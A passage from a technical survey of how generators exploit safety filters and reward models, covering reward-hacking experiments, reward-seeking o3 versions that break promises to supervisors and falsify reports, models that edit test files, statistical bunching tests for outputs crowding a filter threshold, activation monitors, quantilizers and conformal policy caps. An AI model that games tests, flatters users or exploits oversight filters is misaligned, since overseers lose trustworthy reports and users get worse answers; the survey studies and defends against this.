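where R is the reward model's score, A is the auditor's estimate and γ sets the severity. With γ = 2, an answer with a reward of 0.9 keeps 0.71 if A is 0.89 but only 0.04 if A is 0.21.

They tested three kinds of exploitation: sycophantic answers that give up a correct claim when the user disagrees, padded answers that gain reward through length, and code that passes its tests through memorized outputs or altered checks. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The third column shows a simpler defense, retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers.

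| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Ordinary training greatly increased all three. The auditor removed most of the increase with little loss of usefulness. On the sycophancy task, helpfulness was 78.6, compared with 79.2 under ordinary training. The share of programs that passed new tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. But the final model still gamed its tests almost five times as often as the starting model, so the combined reward could still be exploited.

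The reward alone could not separate good answers from exploits. In a comparison of 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with rewards above 0.85, the average rewards were 0.91 and 0.89. Beigi and colleagues had chosen the groups to have similar rewards, so these averages show only that genuine and exploitative answers can receive similar rewards. Their analysis of the mix of answers in that range is more informative. Exploits outnumbered genuine answers by 74 to 32 for sycophancy, 109 to 10 for length and 303 to 2 for code. If the reward were a filter's score, the outputs that passed by the widest margins would be mostly exploits, which is the pattern that graded feedback encourages.

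Exploitation also spread between tasks. Training a hacker only to game code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one only on sycophancy raised the share of programs it gamed from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detection carried over between sycophancy and length but, unlike exploitation, barely carried over to or from code. Beigi and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that the auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, where 0.5 is chance. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other, while transfer to or from code gave only 0.55 to 0.62.

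The auditor stayed fixed during the second stage, so it was part of the scorer that the new generator was learning to satisfy. Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor could withstand that pressure because it had trained against a hacker trying to evade it. Their results support this argument in the training runs they report, but a longer run or a more capable generator might still find the auditor's own errors.

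### Checking one classifier with another

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), working in drug discovery, tested what happens to a second classifier's score when a generator optimizes against the first, in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. The second classifier was a *held-out filter*, meaning the generator never received its verdicts. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) repeated the experiment and disputed its interpretation in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

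The task was to design molecules that act on a particular protein. Renz and colleagues used three small datasets of 667 to 842 molecules, of which only 40 to 140 were active. They split each dataset in half and trained three classifiers of the same type:

- the optimized classifier, trained on the first half, whose score guided the generator
- a control trained on the same half with a different random seed
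- a control trained on the second half

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that predicted activity. Three generators then searched for molecules that the first classifier would score highly. One was a neural network that repeatedly retrained on its own highest-scoring molecules, so it was trained directly on the classifier's verdicts. The other two searched without this retraining.

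The optimized score rose steadily, while both control scores leveled off much lower and sometimes fell. One control differed from the optimized classifier only in its random seed, so part of the gain seemed to come from quirks specific to that classifier. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting these quirks.

Langevin and colleagues replied that the classifiers had disagreed from the start. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close variants of those molecules, and scored the whole set with all three classifiers. On one dataset, the molecules that the optimized classifier rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the control trained on the other half of the data. A generator that proposed only ordinary molecules with high scores would therefore have produced a gap too. The gap during optimization was no larger than would be expected from this disagreement.

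They then set up two tasks on which the classifiers agreed well beforehand, and the gap nearly disappeared. But they also started the generators from molecules similar to the classifiers' training data, which Renz and colleagues had not done, so the classifiers' agreement may not fully explain why the gap shrank.

Both sides accept that the optimized classifier overrated the molecules, but they disagree about what caused the gap. Langevin and colleagues' explanation is close to the optimizer's curse. For someone who relies on the classifier, the result is filter exploitation under either explanation if the controls are closer to the truth, but nobody synthesized the molecules to check whether they are.

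Agreement between classifiers didn't guarantee useful molecules either. In the two new tasks, some designs scored well with all three classifiers but contained implausible structures, such as long chains with sulfur-sulfur bonds. The classifiers were trained on similar data and used the same representation of molecules, so they made the same errors.

### Models that follow the grader

A generator can exploit a scorer without representing it internally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training also produces *reward-seeking* models, which act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

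Their method changes those beliefs and measures the effect. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The documents never showed how an AI behaves, so the copies couldn't imitate an example. Including both preferences also matters, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

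The main subjects were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that developed its capabilities without any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then needed that tool to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
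| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

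Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership and an invented European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, which suggests that the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

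A further test used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On one style choice, the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The hacking version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hacking models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

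After learning what a new filter accepts, a generator like this could adapt to it without finding the filter's errors by trial and error. The experiments don't test this. They involve no safety classifier or threshold, and the grader in the documents makes no mistakes for a model to exploit, so they don't show a model keeping its outputs near a filter's boundary or exploiting a filter.

The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, and Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably. A small difference in another model could therefore mean either that it ignores its grader or only that the documents failed to change its behavior.

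## Testing whether outputs crowd the threshold

An operator can check whether outputs crowd the threshold by looking at the distribution of filter scores. The outputs that users received are the easiest data to get, but they are misleading on their own. Suppose an untrained generator's scores follow a bell curve centered on 0.60, and the filter blocks everything above 0.50. Passed outputs then become more common as scores rise to 0.50, where they stop. A chart of these outputs would appear to show crowding at the threshold, even though the filter has only removed the rest of the curve.

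The operator needs to log every proposal's score before the filter acts, along with the prompt, the generator's version and the threshold in force. If a filter stops replies partway, the last score it records for each is the first one to exceed the threshold, often by very little, so stopped replies cluster artificially just above the threshold. To avoid this, the operator can let the generator finish a sample of replies without releasing them and score them in full.

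### Excess just under the threshold

Economists have methods for this problem because people also adjust to thresholds. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) mentions studies of reported incomes that cluster at the edges of tax brackets, and of speeds on traffic tickets, where clusters reveal which police officers are lenient. To estimate this *bunching*, an analyst draws a histogram, leaves out a window around the threshold and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The estimate is the number of cases in the window minus the number the curve predicts.

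In an invented log of 1,000 proposals, with a threshold of 0.50, the fitted curve predicts 44 scores between 0.48 and 0.50, but the log contains 118. If each proposal independently had a 4.4% chance of landing in that range, the count would have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.044 × 0.956), or about 6.5, so the excess of 74 is about 11 standard deviations. This calculation ignores uncertainty in the curve, and real proposals are rarely independent. If the log consisted of 100 prompts with ten nearly identical replies to each, the excess would be only 3.6 standard deviations.

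McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed a test that looks for a jump at the threshold itself. He imagines a doctor who randomly sends patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give a drug only to those in room A. If patients learn of the plan, room A gets crowded. The test starts with a fine histogram in which no bin crosses the threshold. It then smooths the histogram separately on each side, which gives a density just below the threshold, f₋, and one just above it, f₊. The test statistic is

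θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋,

which is zero if there is no jump. Its standard error is approximately √(4.8 × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)/(nh)), where n is the number of cases and h is how far from the threshold a case can be and still count.

Suppose the invented log has 42 proposals between 0.50 and 0.52, and scores are spread evenly within each bin. With h = 0.02, θ is −1.03 and its standard error is 0.39, so the jump is 2.6 standard errors. This is weaker evidence than the bunching estimate because the test uses only the 160 proposals nearest the threshold, but it doesn't depend on a curve fitted across the gap.

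In McCrary's simulations with 1,000 cases and no manipulation, the test gave a false positive 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. On real data, it found a clear jump at 50% in votes on bills within the US House of Representatives, where members can trade votes, but none in popular elections to the House, where voters can't easily coordinate.

A jump in the density at the threshold requires precise control over the score. Control with a random element, which McCrary calls "partial manipulation", typically leaves the density continuous. A trained generator may well have only this partial control. In the earlier aiming example, a generator with a σ of 1 did best by aiming at 8.4 under a threshold of 10. Its scores would form a smooth hump with no jump at 10, so McCrary's test would miss the hump, but a bunching estimate with a wide enough window could find it. *Diffuse Bunching with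 Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) notes a similar pattern in incomes, which spread out around tax thresholds where simple theory predicts a sharp spike.

Both methods assume that the distribution would otherwise be smooth. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* proves that without a limit on how steep a smooth distribution can be, a broad class of tests detects a real spike no more often than it raises a false alarm. A test may also find no significant jump because there is too little data. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests on data from 36 publications that compare cases on either side of a cutoff. In over 44% of the tests, the data could not rule out a 50% jump at the cutoff.

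Some filters produce scores that don't suit these methods. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their classifier with reasoning models that write out a verdict. Scores derived from those verdicts tend to cluster near 0 or 1. One such model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, nearly matched their classifier on harmful requests, with an F1 score of 88.5% against 88.8%. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful items caught. But when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught only 46.6% of the harmful ones, while the classifier caught 78.6%. With a guard like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, few outputs score near a threshold in the middle of the scale, and scores cluster at the ends even before any optimization.

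A narrow peak in the scores can also cause a false alarm. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) applied density tests to the scores that decide when a classifier hands a case to a person. The tests found little evidence of a jump in density on most datasets, but most of them detected one on Galaxy Zoo because the scores clustered tightly around a single value.

Guards that give whole-number ratings require a different test. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) describes a test by the economist Frandsen that counts cases on either side of the cutoff. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) points out that the analyst has to choose by hand how much unevenness to treat as normal. If a guard returns only pass or fail, there is no distribution to test.

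Even a clear cluster does not show how harmful the outputs actually are. The 74 extra proposals could all be harmless, and harmful replies with very low scores would not appear near the threshold.

### Comparing with the generator before optimization

A fitted curve estimates what the scores would look like without the threshold. Developers can often measure this instead, because they still have the generator from before training. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) gives another reason to distrust the curve by showing that standard methods can find too much bunching when a person's choices in one year depend on those in earlier years. Training has a similar dependence, since each version of the generator builds on the last and faces the same filter.

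The table extends the invented example. Each column gives the number of proposals in each range, out of 1,000.

| Filter score | Before training | Trained with threshold 0.50 | Trained with threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38–0.40 | 54 | 53 | 124 |
| 0.40–0.42 | 53 | 52 | 47 |
| 0.48–0.50 | 46 | 118 | 45 |
| 0.50–0.52 | 45 | 42 | 44 |

Training with a threshold of 0.50 raised the number of proposals scoring just below it from 46 to 118. The difference of 72 is about six standard errors. This is fewer than the 11 standard deviations given above because this calculation allows for chance variation in both counts. Scoring more proposals from the old generator would reduce that noise.

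The comparison is fair only if both generators are tested with the same prompts, sampling settings and filter version. The other score ranges barely changed, so the growth is specific to scores near the threshold. If training had simply made replies more detailed, scores might have risen everywhere and filled the last bin as well. The growth could still be a coincidence, for example if training favored a style of reply that happens to score 0.49.

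### Moving the threshold

To rule out coincidence, developers can train another copy of the generator with a different threshold. In the last column of the table, the cluster has moved to just below 0.40, which is strong evidence that the threshold causes it. A style that happened to score 0.49 would have become rarer under the lower threshold, without producing a new cluster below 0.40. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would separate the explanations more clearly, because a style that scored 0.49 by chance could stay there. Developers should raise the threshold only in a test environment, but lowering it is safe in deployment, apart from the extra refusals.

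How quickly the outputs change after the threshold moves shows where the optimization happens. If the generator learned to stay below the old threshold, its drafts won't change until it gets more training. In best-of-n sampling, the delivered outputs can shift immediately because the search uses the new threshold, even though the drafts stay the same.

When retraining is too expensive, developers can still run the density test at scores that were never thresholds. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2019) used similar checks on trial results, which count as statistically significant when a measure called z exceeds 1.96. It found a break at 1.96 in industry-sponsored phase III trials but no sign of manipulation in phase II. It then tested the phase III trials at 2.01 and 2.46, because inflating results to just past the threshold should leave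 a drop at higher values. If the density of a filter's scores jumped at several points that were never thresholds, that would suggest the scores themselves are uneven.

A cluster that doesn't move is weaker evidence, because the second training run may have been too short. Even if the cluster moves, all the replies in it may be harmless.

### Held-out filters and human audits

To find out how harmful the outputs are, an operator needs a measure that the generator has not been optimized against, either scores from a held-out filter or human labels on a sample of outputs. Developers shouldn't use this measure to choose among versions of the generator, because that would make it part of the optimization.

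Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, show how such a measure can reveal a problem during training. They trained models to satisfy written lists of criteria, using an inexpensive language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another company graded the model's answers to a separate set of difficult medical questions. For a model with 8 billion parameters, both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

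The change in direction is more informative than the size of the gap, because a fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, which could produce the same pattern. So they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the answers changed. Both analyses pointed to template-like shortcuts.

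A panel of judges depends less on any one judge's errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three judges from different model families and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Requiring agreement can create a gap even before training. If each judge independently recognized 95% of the criteria an answer truly met, the panel would credit only 86%. The gap after training should therefore be compared with the gap before it, as in the dispute over molecule classifiers that disagreed from the start.

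*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a more targeted count. It uses a judge not used in training to count hacks among only the outputs that score higher on the training reward than the same model's earlier ones. A high count indicates that the reward itself favors hacks.

An auditor could label two samples of outputs that passed the safety filter, one from just below the threshold and one from far below it. Harm concentrated in the first sample would suggest that the filter makes small scoring errors near the threshold. Harm in the second would show that the filter scores some harmful outputs as clearly safe, so a wide margin doesn't rule out harm. Detecting rare harm requires large samples, because even if an audit of 300 outputs finds nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A held-out filter, which wasn't used in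 training, can score far more outputs, but it misses any errors it shares with the filter that was.

### Removing the filter in a safe environment

Dependence on a filter is clearest when the filter is turned off. In work by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, some quadrotor policies flew well only with their filter. Developers can run this test in a simulator, or on an isolated computer with fake accounts and data, where unsafe actions do no damage.

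For single replies from a chat assistant, the test adds little to a complete log, because the log already shows what the user would have received without the filter. It adds much more for an agent that takes many steps, because an action the filter would have blocked now takes effect, and the agent has to continue from a situation it may never have seen in training.

Developers should run the same test on the generator from before training, or they can't tell whether training behind the filter caused the unsafe actions. They should also let the filter record its verdicts without blocking anything, so they can distinguish the harmful actions it would have blocked, which indicate dependence, from those it would have passed, which indicate exploitation. Good behavior in the test is only limited reassurance, because a simulator may leave out the situations in which the generator relies on its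 filter most.

### Detecting exploitation from inside the model

Some detectors check a model's internal activations for signs of reward hacking instead of relying on its scores. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three small open models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into simpler features, to process the last four layers' activations. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart and estimate the probability of hacking at each token. The monitor averages these estimates over an answer and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

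Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on the original two versions and on new ones trained with 5% to 90% hacking examples, using GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as the correct labels. F1 was 1.0 for the ordinary versions and between 0.76 and 0.96 for all the others. They don't report a false-alarm rate, but a perfect F1 means that the monitor raised no false alarms on the ordinary versions. It had learned from those same versions, so a new harmless model would be a harder test. The monitor can raise an alarm before the answer is complete. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's.

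Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's behavior before and after training. For each prompt, they take one reply from the trained model and four from the original, and train a network R to pick out the trained model's reply. The probability it assigns to reply i is

e^(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Rⱼ),

where the sum covers all five replies. R therefore learns to score highly whatever training made more common, which makes it an estimate of the reward the model was actually following. A sparse autoencoder splits R into features, and the method flags those that contribute unusually much to the score of known hacks. An answer's hacking score is the total contribution of the flagged features.

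The method's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.91 in three settings, including one where the model had learned to refuse harmless requests. The original reward model's score had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.72. Beigi and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate either, but if the scores of hacks and ordinary answers followed bell curves of equal width, the method would catch roughly 45% to 60% of hacks while flagging 5% of ordinary answers. If 1% of answers were hacks, only about one flag in nine would be correct, even at the upper end of that range. The method also needs 100 to 500 labeled hacks of the relevant kind, so it can miss a kind of exploitation that nobody has anticipated.

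### Predicting exploitation before training

Deng and colleagues built their collection of coding runs to predict when hacking would take over. Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities that the model writes a correct program, a hack or something else for each programming problem, without modeling the network's weights. It learns from a few real runs how the outcomes on one problem change these probabilities on all the others. It can then simulate a new training plan many times, starting from a sample of the untrained model's programs.

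After being fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, SimHack predicted the median step at which hacks would make up half the programs under each of eight training plans for a model with 4 billion. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same plan were off by 23.5%, probably because five runs vary a lot by chance, while SimHack averages over 100 simulated ones. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85, so SimHack is also useful for comparing plans. But it needs a working detector to label hacks in the real runs, and new plans must use the same pool of problems.

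Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, predict which of a judge's errors a model will exploit first. They multiply how often the untrained model writes a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 replies per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of replies and fools the judge 60% of the time produces about 3.1 false rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% of replies and fools the judge 90% of the time produces about 1.2, so they predict the model will exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge is better at catching it.

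Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest product. Ranking patterns by the judge's error rate alone identified the first one exploited in only six of those runs. The product was less reliable as a warning that exploitation would occur. On hard math problems, the lowest product at which models exploited a pattern was 1.92 false rewards per step. Models exploited 14 of the 24 patterns that reached this level, and in nine of the other ten cases a pattern with a higher product took over first. On easy problems, models exploited no patterns, even at products as high as 9.4.

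The patterns were crude, such as a lone "{" in place of an answer, and the untrained model almost never wrote them. Lyu and colleagues therefore added them to its fine-tuning data, making up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. The predictions were again correct in six further runs with only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples. A developer could make the same calculation for a safety filter by measuring how often the generator produces each kind of harmful reply and how often the filter passes it. The calculation would miss any exploit too rare to appear in the initial sample.

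## Ways to reduce the pressure and its harm

If an operator finds outputs clustering near the filter's threshold, or harmful outputs passing it, they can change the filter, the strength of the optimization, the feedback the generator receives, or the actions the generator can take. Few of these changes help with boundary-hugging, filter exploitation and filter dependence all at once, and a change that reduces one of these problems can make another worse.

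### A stricter threshold

Lowering the threshold is the simplest change, but optimization still pushes replies up to the new threshold. In the earlier one-prompt example, where a reply with score x has usefulness 10x − x², lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 moves the best permitted reply's score from 3 to 2. The margin is still zero, and usefulness falls from 21 to 16. Lowering the threshold again, to 1, reduces usefulness to 9.

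Lowering the filter's threshold provides a buffer, as enlarging obstacles does for a route planner. Suppose replies are harmful when their true harm is above 3, and the filter never underestimates harm by more than 0.5. A threshold of 2.5 then blocks every harmful reply, even if replies gather just below it. But if the filter gives a harmful reply a score of 0.1, no practical threshold will catch it. A stricter threshold makes outputs near the boundary less dangerous and prevents exploitation of small errors, but not of large ones. It also leaves the system dependent on the filter, because the generator can keep proposing unsafe outputs.

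An operator can also require every output to pass two filters. If each misses 5% of harmful outputs and their errors are independent, 0.25% of harmful outputs get past both. If they miss the same outputs, the second filter catches nothing more. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that combining several good reward models reduces reward hacking, but that the hacking persists where the models share errors. The second filter also blocks some harmless outputs that the first would have passed.

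### Calibrating on what the optimizer returns

Testing a margin on random cases can make it look much safer than it is, as happened with the reactor and the chemical plant. Thind and colleagues therefore test margins on the designs the optimizer returns, a method they call selected-risk calibration.

They compared margins of five shapes. One was constant, one was proportional to a neural network's estimate of the filter's local error, and three were mixtures of those two. A larger margin makes the returned designs worse by the standard of the objective, so they compared the shapes at equal cost. At each cost level, the procedure has four steps:

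1. For each shape, adjust the size of the margin on 100 objectives until its average cost is within 1% of the target.
2. Run the optimizer with each of the five margins on 300 new objectives, check every returned design in the simulator, and keep the shape with the fewest unsafe designs.
3. Fix that margin, run the optimizer on another 300 new objectives, and count the unsafe designs. A run that finds no acceptable design counts as unsafe.
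4. Certify the margin if the count is 19 or less.

The third step needs new objectives because the winner of the second step may partly have been lucky, which is the optimizer's curse again.

The limit of 19 comes from a target of at most 12% selected risk. A margin with a risk of exactly 12% would produce 36 unsafe designs in 300 on average, but it could produce fewer by chance. Thind and colleagues tested 40 margins and wanted at most a 5% probability of wrongly certifying any of them. They therefore limited each test's error probability to 0.05/40, or 0.125%, and 19 is the highest count of unsafe designs that meets this standard.

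The procedure certified 28 of the 40 margins. Thind and colleagues then tried 30 of them on 200 fresh objectives each. The 22 certified margins in this group produced unsafe designs at most 5% of the time, and the eight rejected ones did so 13% to 20% of the time. When they repeated the certification with new objectives, only one decision changed, for a margin that had 18 unsafe designs in the first test and 28 in the second.

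Making the designs safer lowered their quality. At the lowest level of quality loss for each system, the procedure certified 8 of 16 margins, and at the highest it certified 14 of 16. A constant margin was the best shape in 22 of 24 cases for the reactor but in none of the 16 for the chemical plant.

Each cost level required 1,800 simulator checks: 1,500 to choose the shape and 300 to certify the result. For a chat assistant, each check might be a careful human judgment, and a 12% target would be far too high. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of returned replies are harmful, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 replies and find none harmful.

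The certificate also applies only to the optimizer that Thind and colleagues tested. A different solver, or the same solver with a different number of starting points, can return different designs, so it needs a new certificate. A language model in training changes with every update, so developers would have to certify the finished version, along with any search procedure that uses it.

The guarantee also weakens if the objectives change. If 5% of future objectives are of a new kind and the rest follow the old distribution, the bound rises from 12% to 17%. Even without such a change, the bound covers only the average risk across objectives. Thind and colleagues drew objectives equally from five families, so an overall risk of 12% could mean a 60% failure rate in one family and none in the others.

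This method addresses filter exploitation. It allows outputs to cluster at the filter's boundary as long as they are safe. It can't detect whether the system depends on the filter, because it checks only the outputs that get through.

### Choosing at random from the best

Developers can optimize less instead of improving the filter. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method for this called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of outputs that people consider ordinary, such as actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks the outputs by usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

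With q = 0.1, outputs in the top tenth become ten times as likely as before, and all others become impossible. No kind of harm can therefore become more than ten times as likely. In general, a quantilizer multiplies the base rate of harm by at most 1/q.

In the earlier worked example, 0.5% of drafts were harmful and passed the filter. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 limits the chance of outputting such a draft to 5%, compared with 39% for best-of-100 when harmful drafts always look most useful. If the system discards blocked drafts before ranking the rest, the base rate is 0.55% and the limit is 5.5%. With q = 0.01, the limit is 50%, which gives little protection.

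Best-of-n has a similar limit, because n draws can make an output at most n times as likely. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore have the same worst case, but the quantilizer's output is on average at the 95th percentile of usefulness, while that of best-of-10 is at the 91st. No method with the same limit can do better, because the best policy is to make the top-ranked outputs ten times as likely until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does.

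A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that people must be able to sample from this distribution many times without getting a bad output. At a base rate of 0.5%, a million replies would include about 5,000 harmful ones, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that to 50,000. *When to use quantilization* offers a reason for hope when the base distribution comes from human demonstrations. People may forget to penalize some failures, but they are less likely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves. If so, the failures missing from the objective should be rare in the demonstrations.

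When that assumption fails, even weak optimization can be harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs, whose average true reward is 0.31 before optimization. When the proxy overrated rare, poor outputs, unrestricted optimization first raised the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40, while a more limited method ended at 0.60. When the proxy instead favored a worthless output that was already easy to reach, unrestricted optimization and best-of-n both lowered the true reward from the start. Limiting optimization gives little protection against an error so close to the starting point.

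The limit can also fail over many steps. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and picks each one at random from the better half of its options. Any single step becomes at most twice as likely, but a particular sequence of 20 steps can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. If the harm comes from the whole sequence, the system has to rank and sample whole sequences to keep the original limit.

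Quantilizers reduce both exploitation and boundary-hugging because the search no longer returns the most extreme output, but they also give up the very best outputs. They don't reduce dependence, since nothing in the method teaches the generator to propose safer outputs.

HedgeTune and the caution method of Yu and colleagues also aim to weaken the optimization. In training, developers can strengthen the penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the trained model loses more reward to errors in the proxy as those errors grow and the penalty weakens. It also shows how to estimate the best possible gain at each penalty strength from the starting model alone, so developers can judge before training whether a weaker penalty is worth the risk.

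### Capping the distance from a safe policy

A quantilizer leaves open how large q should be. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set a related limit from data. They start with a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and a new policy that training has optimized but nobody has tested. The system then uses a mixture of the two. If π₀(a) is the probability of action a under the safe policy and π(a) is its probability under the new one, the deployed policy chooses a with probability proportional to

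min(π(a), β × π₀(a)).

The number β caps how strongly the new policy can favor any action relative to the safe one. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the new one.

Suppose 1% of the safe policy's actions are harmful and 50% of the new policy's are. With β = 5, the expression is 0.50 for harmless actions and 0.05 for harmful ones. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 raises the harmful share of the deployed policy's actions to 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%, which is more than five times the safe policy's rate. To keep the harmful share at or below 5%, β can be at most about 2.6.

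In practice, nobody knows the new policy's harm rate, so the algorithm estimates it from the safe policy's record:

1. Run the safe policy and record which of its actions violated the limit. Set aside part of this record for calibration.
2. Train the new policy on the rest, and choose a tolerance α for the rate of violations.
3. Starting with the smallest β, work out how much more or less likely the capped policy is to take each recorded action, and weight the record accordingly.
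4. Calculate the weighted violation rate, with an extra term that treats the next action as a violation.
5. Increase β until this estimate first exceeds α, and keep the last value that passed.

The deployed system then draws proposals from one of the two policies and randomly rejects some of them, so that the accepted actions follow the capped distribution.

Starting the search at the safest β and stopping at the first failure prevents developers from passing over a β that fails and choosing a larger one that passes by chance. If they instead estimated the risk at every β and picked the largest that looked safe, they would favor values whose risk the data happened to underestimate.

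For violations that count as 0 or 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected violation rate is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example replaces another. With α = 0.20 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The proof requires that the safe policy really does meet the tolerance and that the kinds of requests stay the same. It also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the working algorithm approximates them.

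Reweighting can work here even though it fails for an optimizer that lands exactly on a filter's boundary. This method's policies are probability distributions over the same actions, and the cap prevents the deployed policy from moving all its probability to actions that the safe policy almost never takes. Controlling rare harms still requires a lot of data. If the largest weight is 10 and the average is 1, the extra term in step 4 exceeds 1% unless there are at least 990 calibration examples, even if none is a violation.

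One set of experiments trained models on data about robot arms, airfoils and healthcare use, with some data points off-limits. With a 20% cap on violations, the method kept violations at that level while the models' prediction errors fell. In some cases the errors were lower than without a cap.

A harder test used a small language model to improve artificial sequences that resemble problems in protein design, and the researchers trained the model on the results after each round. Without a cap, more than 80% of its sequences soon violated the rules. With tolerances above 60%, the cap slightly improved the final results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences. But a violation in this experiment only wastes an attempt, and a tolerance of 60% would be useless for a safety filter. The experiment supports the claim that the cap controls the violation rate, but it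 doesn't show that a strict tolerance would have little effect on the quality of the results.

Prinster and colleagues also used a safest-first search to set the threshold for a filter that removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. Among the claims that remained, the share that were false stayed at or below the target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as it did with the older methods.

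The cap limits exploitation if the recorded violations reflect true harm. If developers record only the original filter's verdicts, the method will repeat that filter's errors. The cap also limits how far scores can shift toward the threshold compared with the safe policy. It limits dependence on the filter only if developers count violations among proposals before the filter acts. If they count only what gets through, a policy that relies on the filter will look safe. A tight cap keeps the system close to its old behavior, which makes it less useful, and rejected proposals use extra computing power.

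### Withholding the filter's verdicts

If the filter's verdicts never reach the generator, training can't reward outputs for fooling the filter. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this case with an example about whole models. In the example, developers have a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals they intended. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

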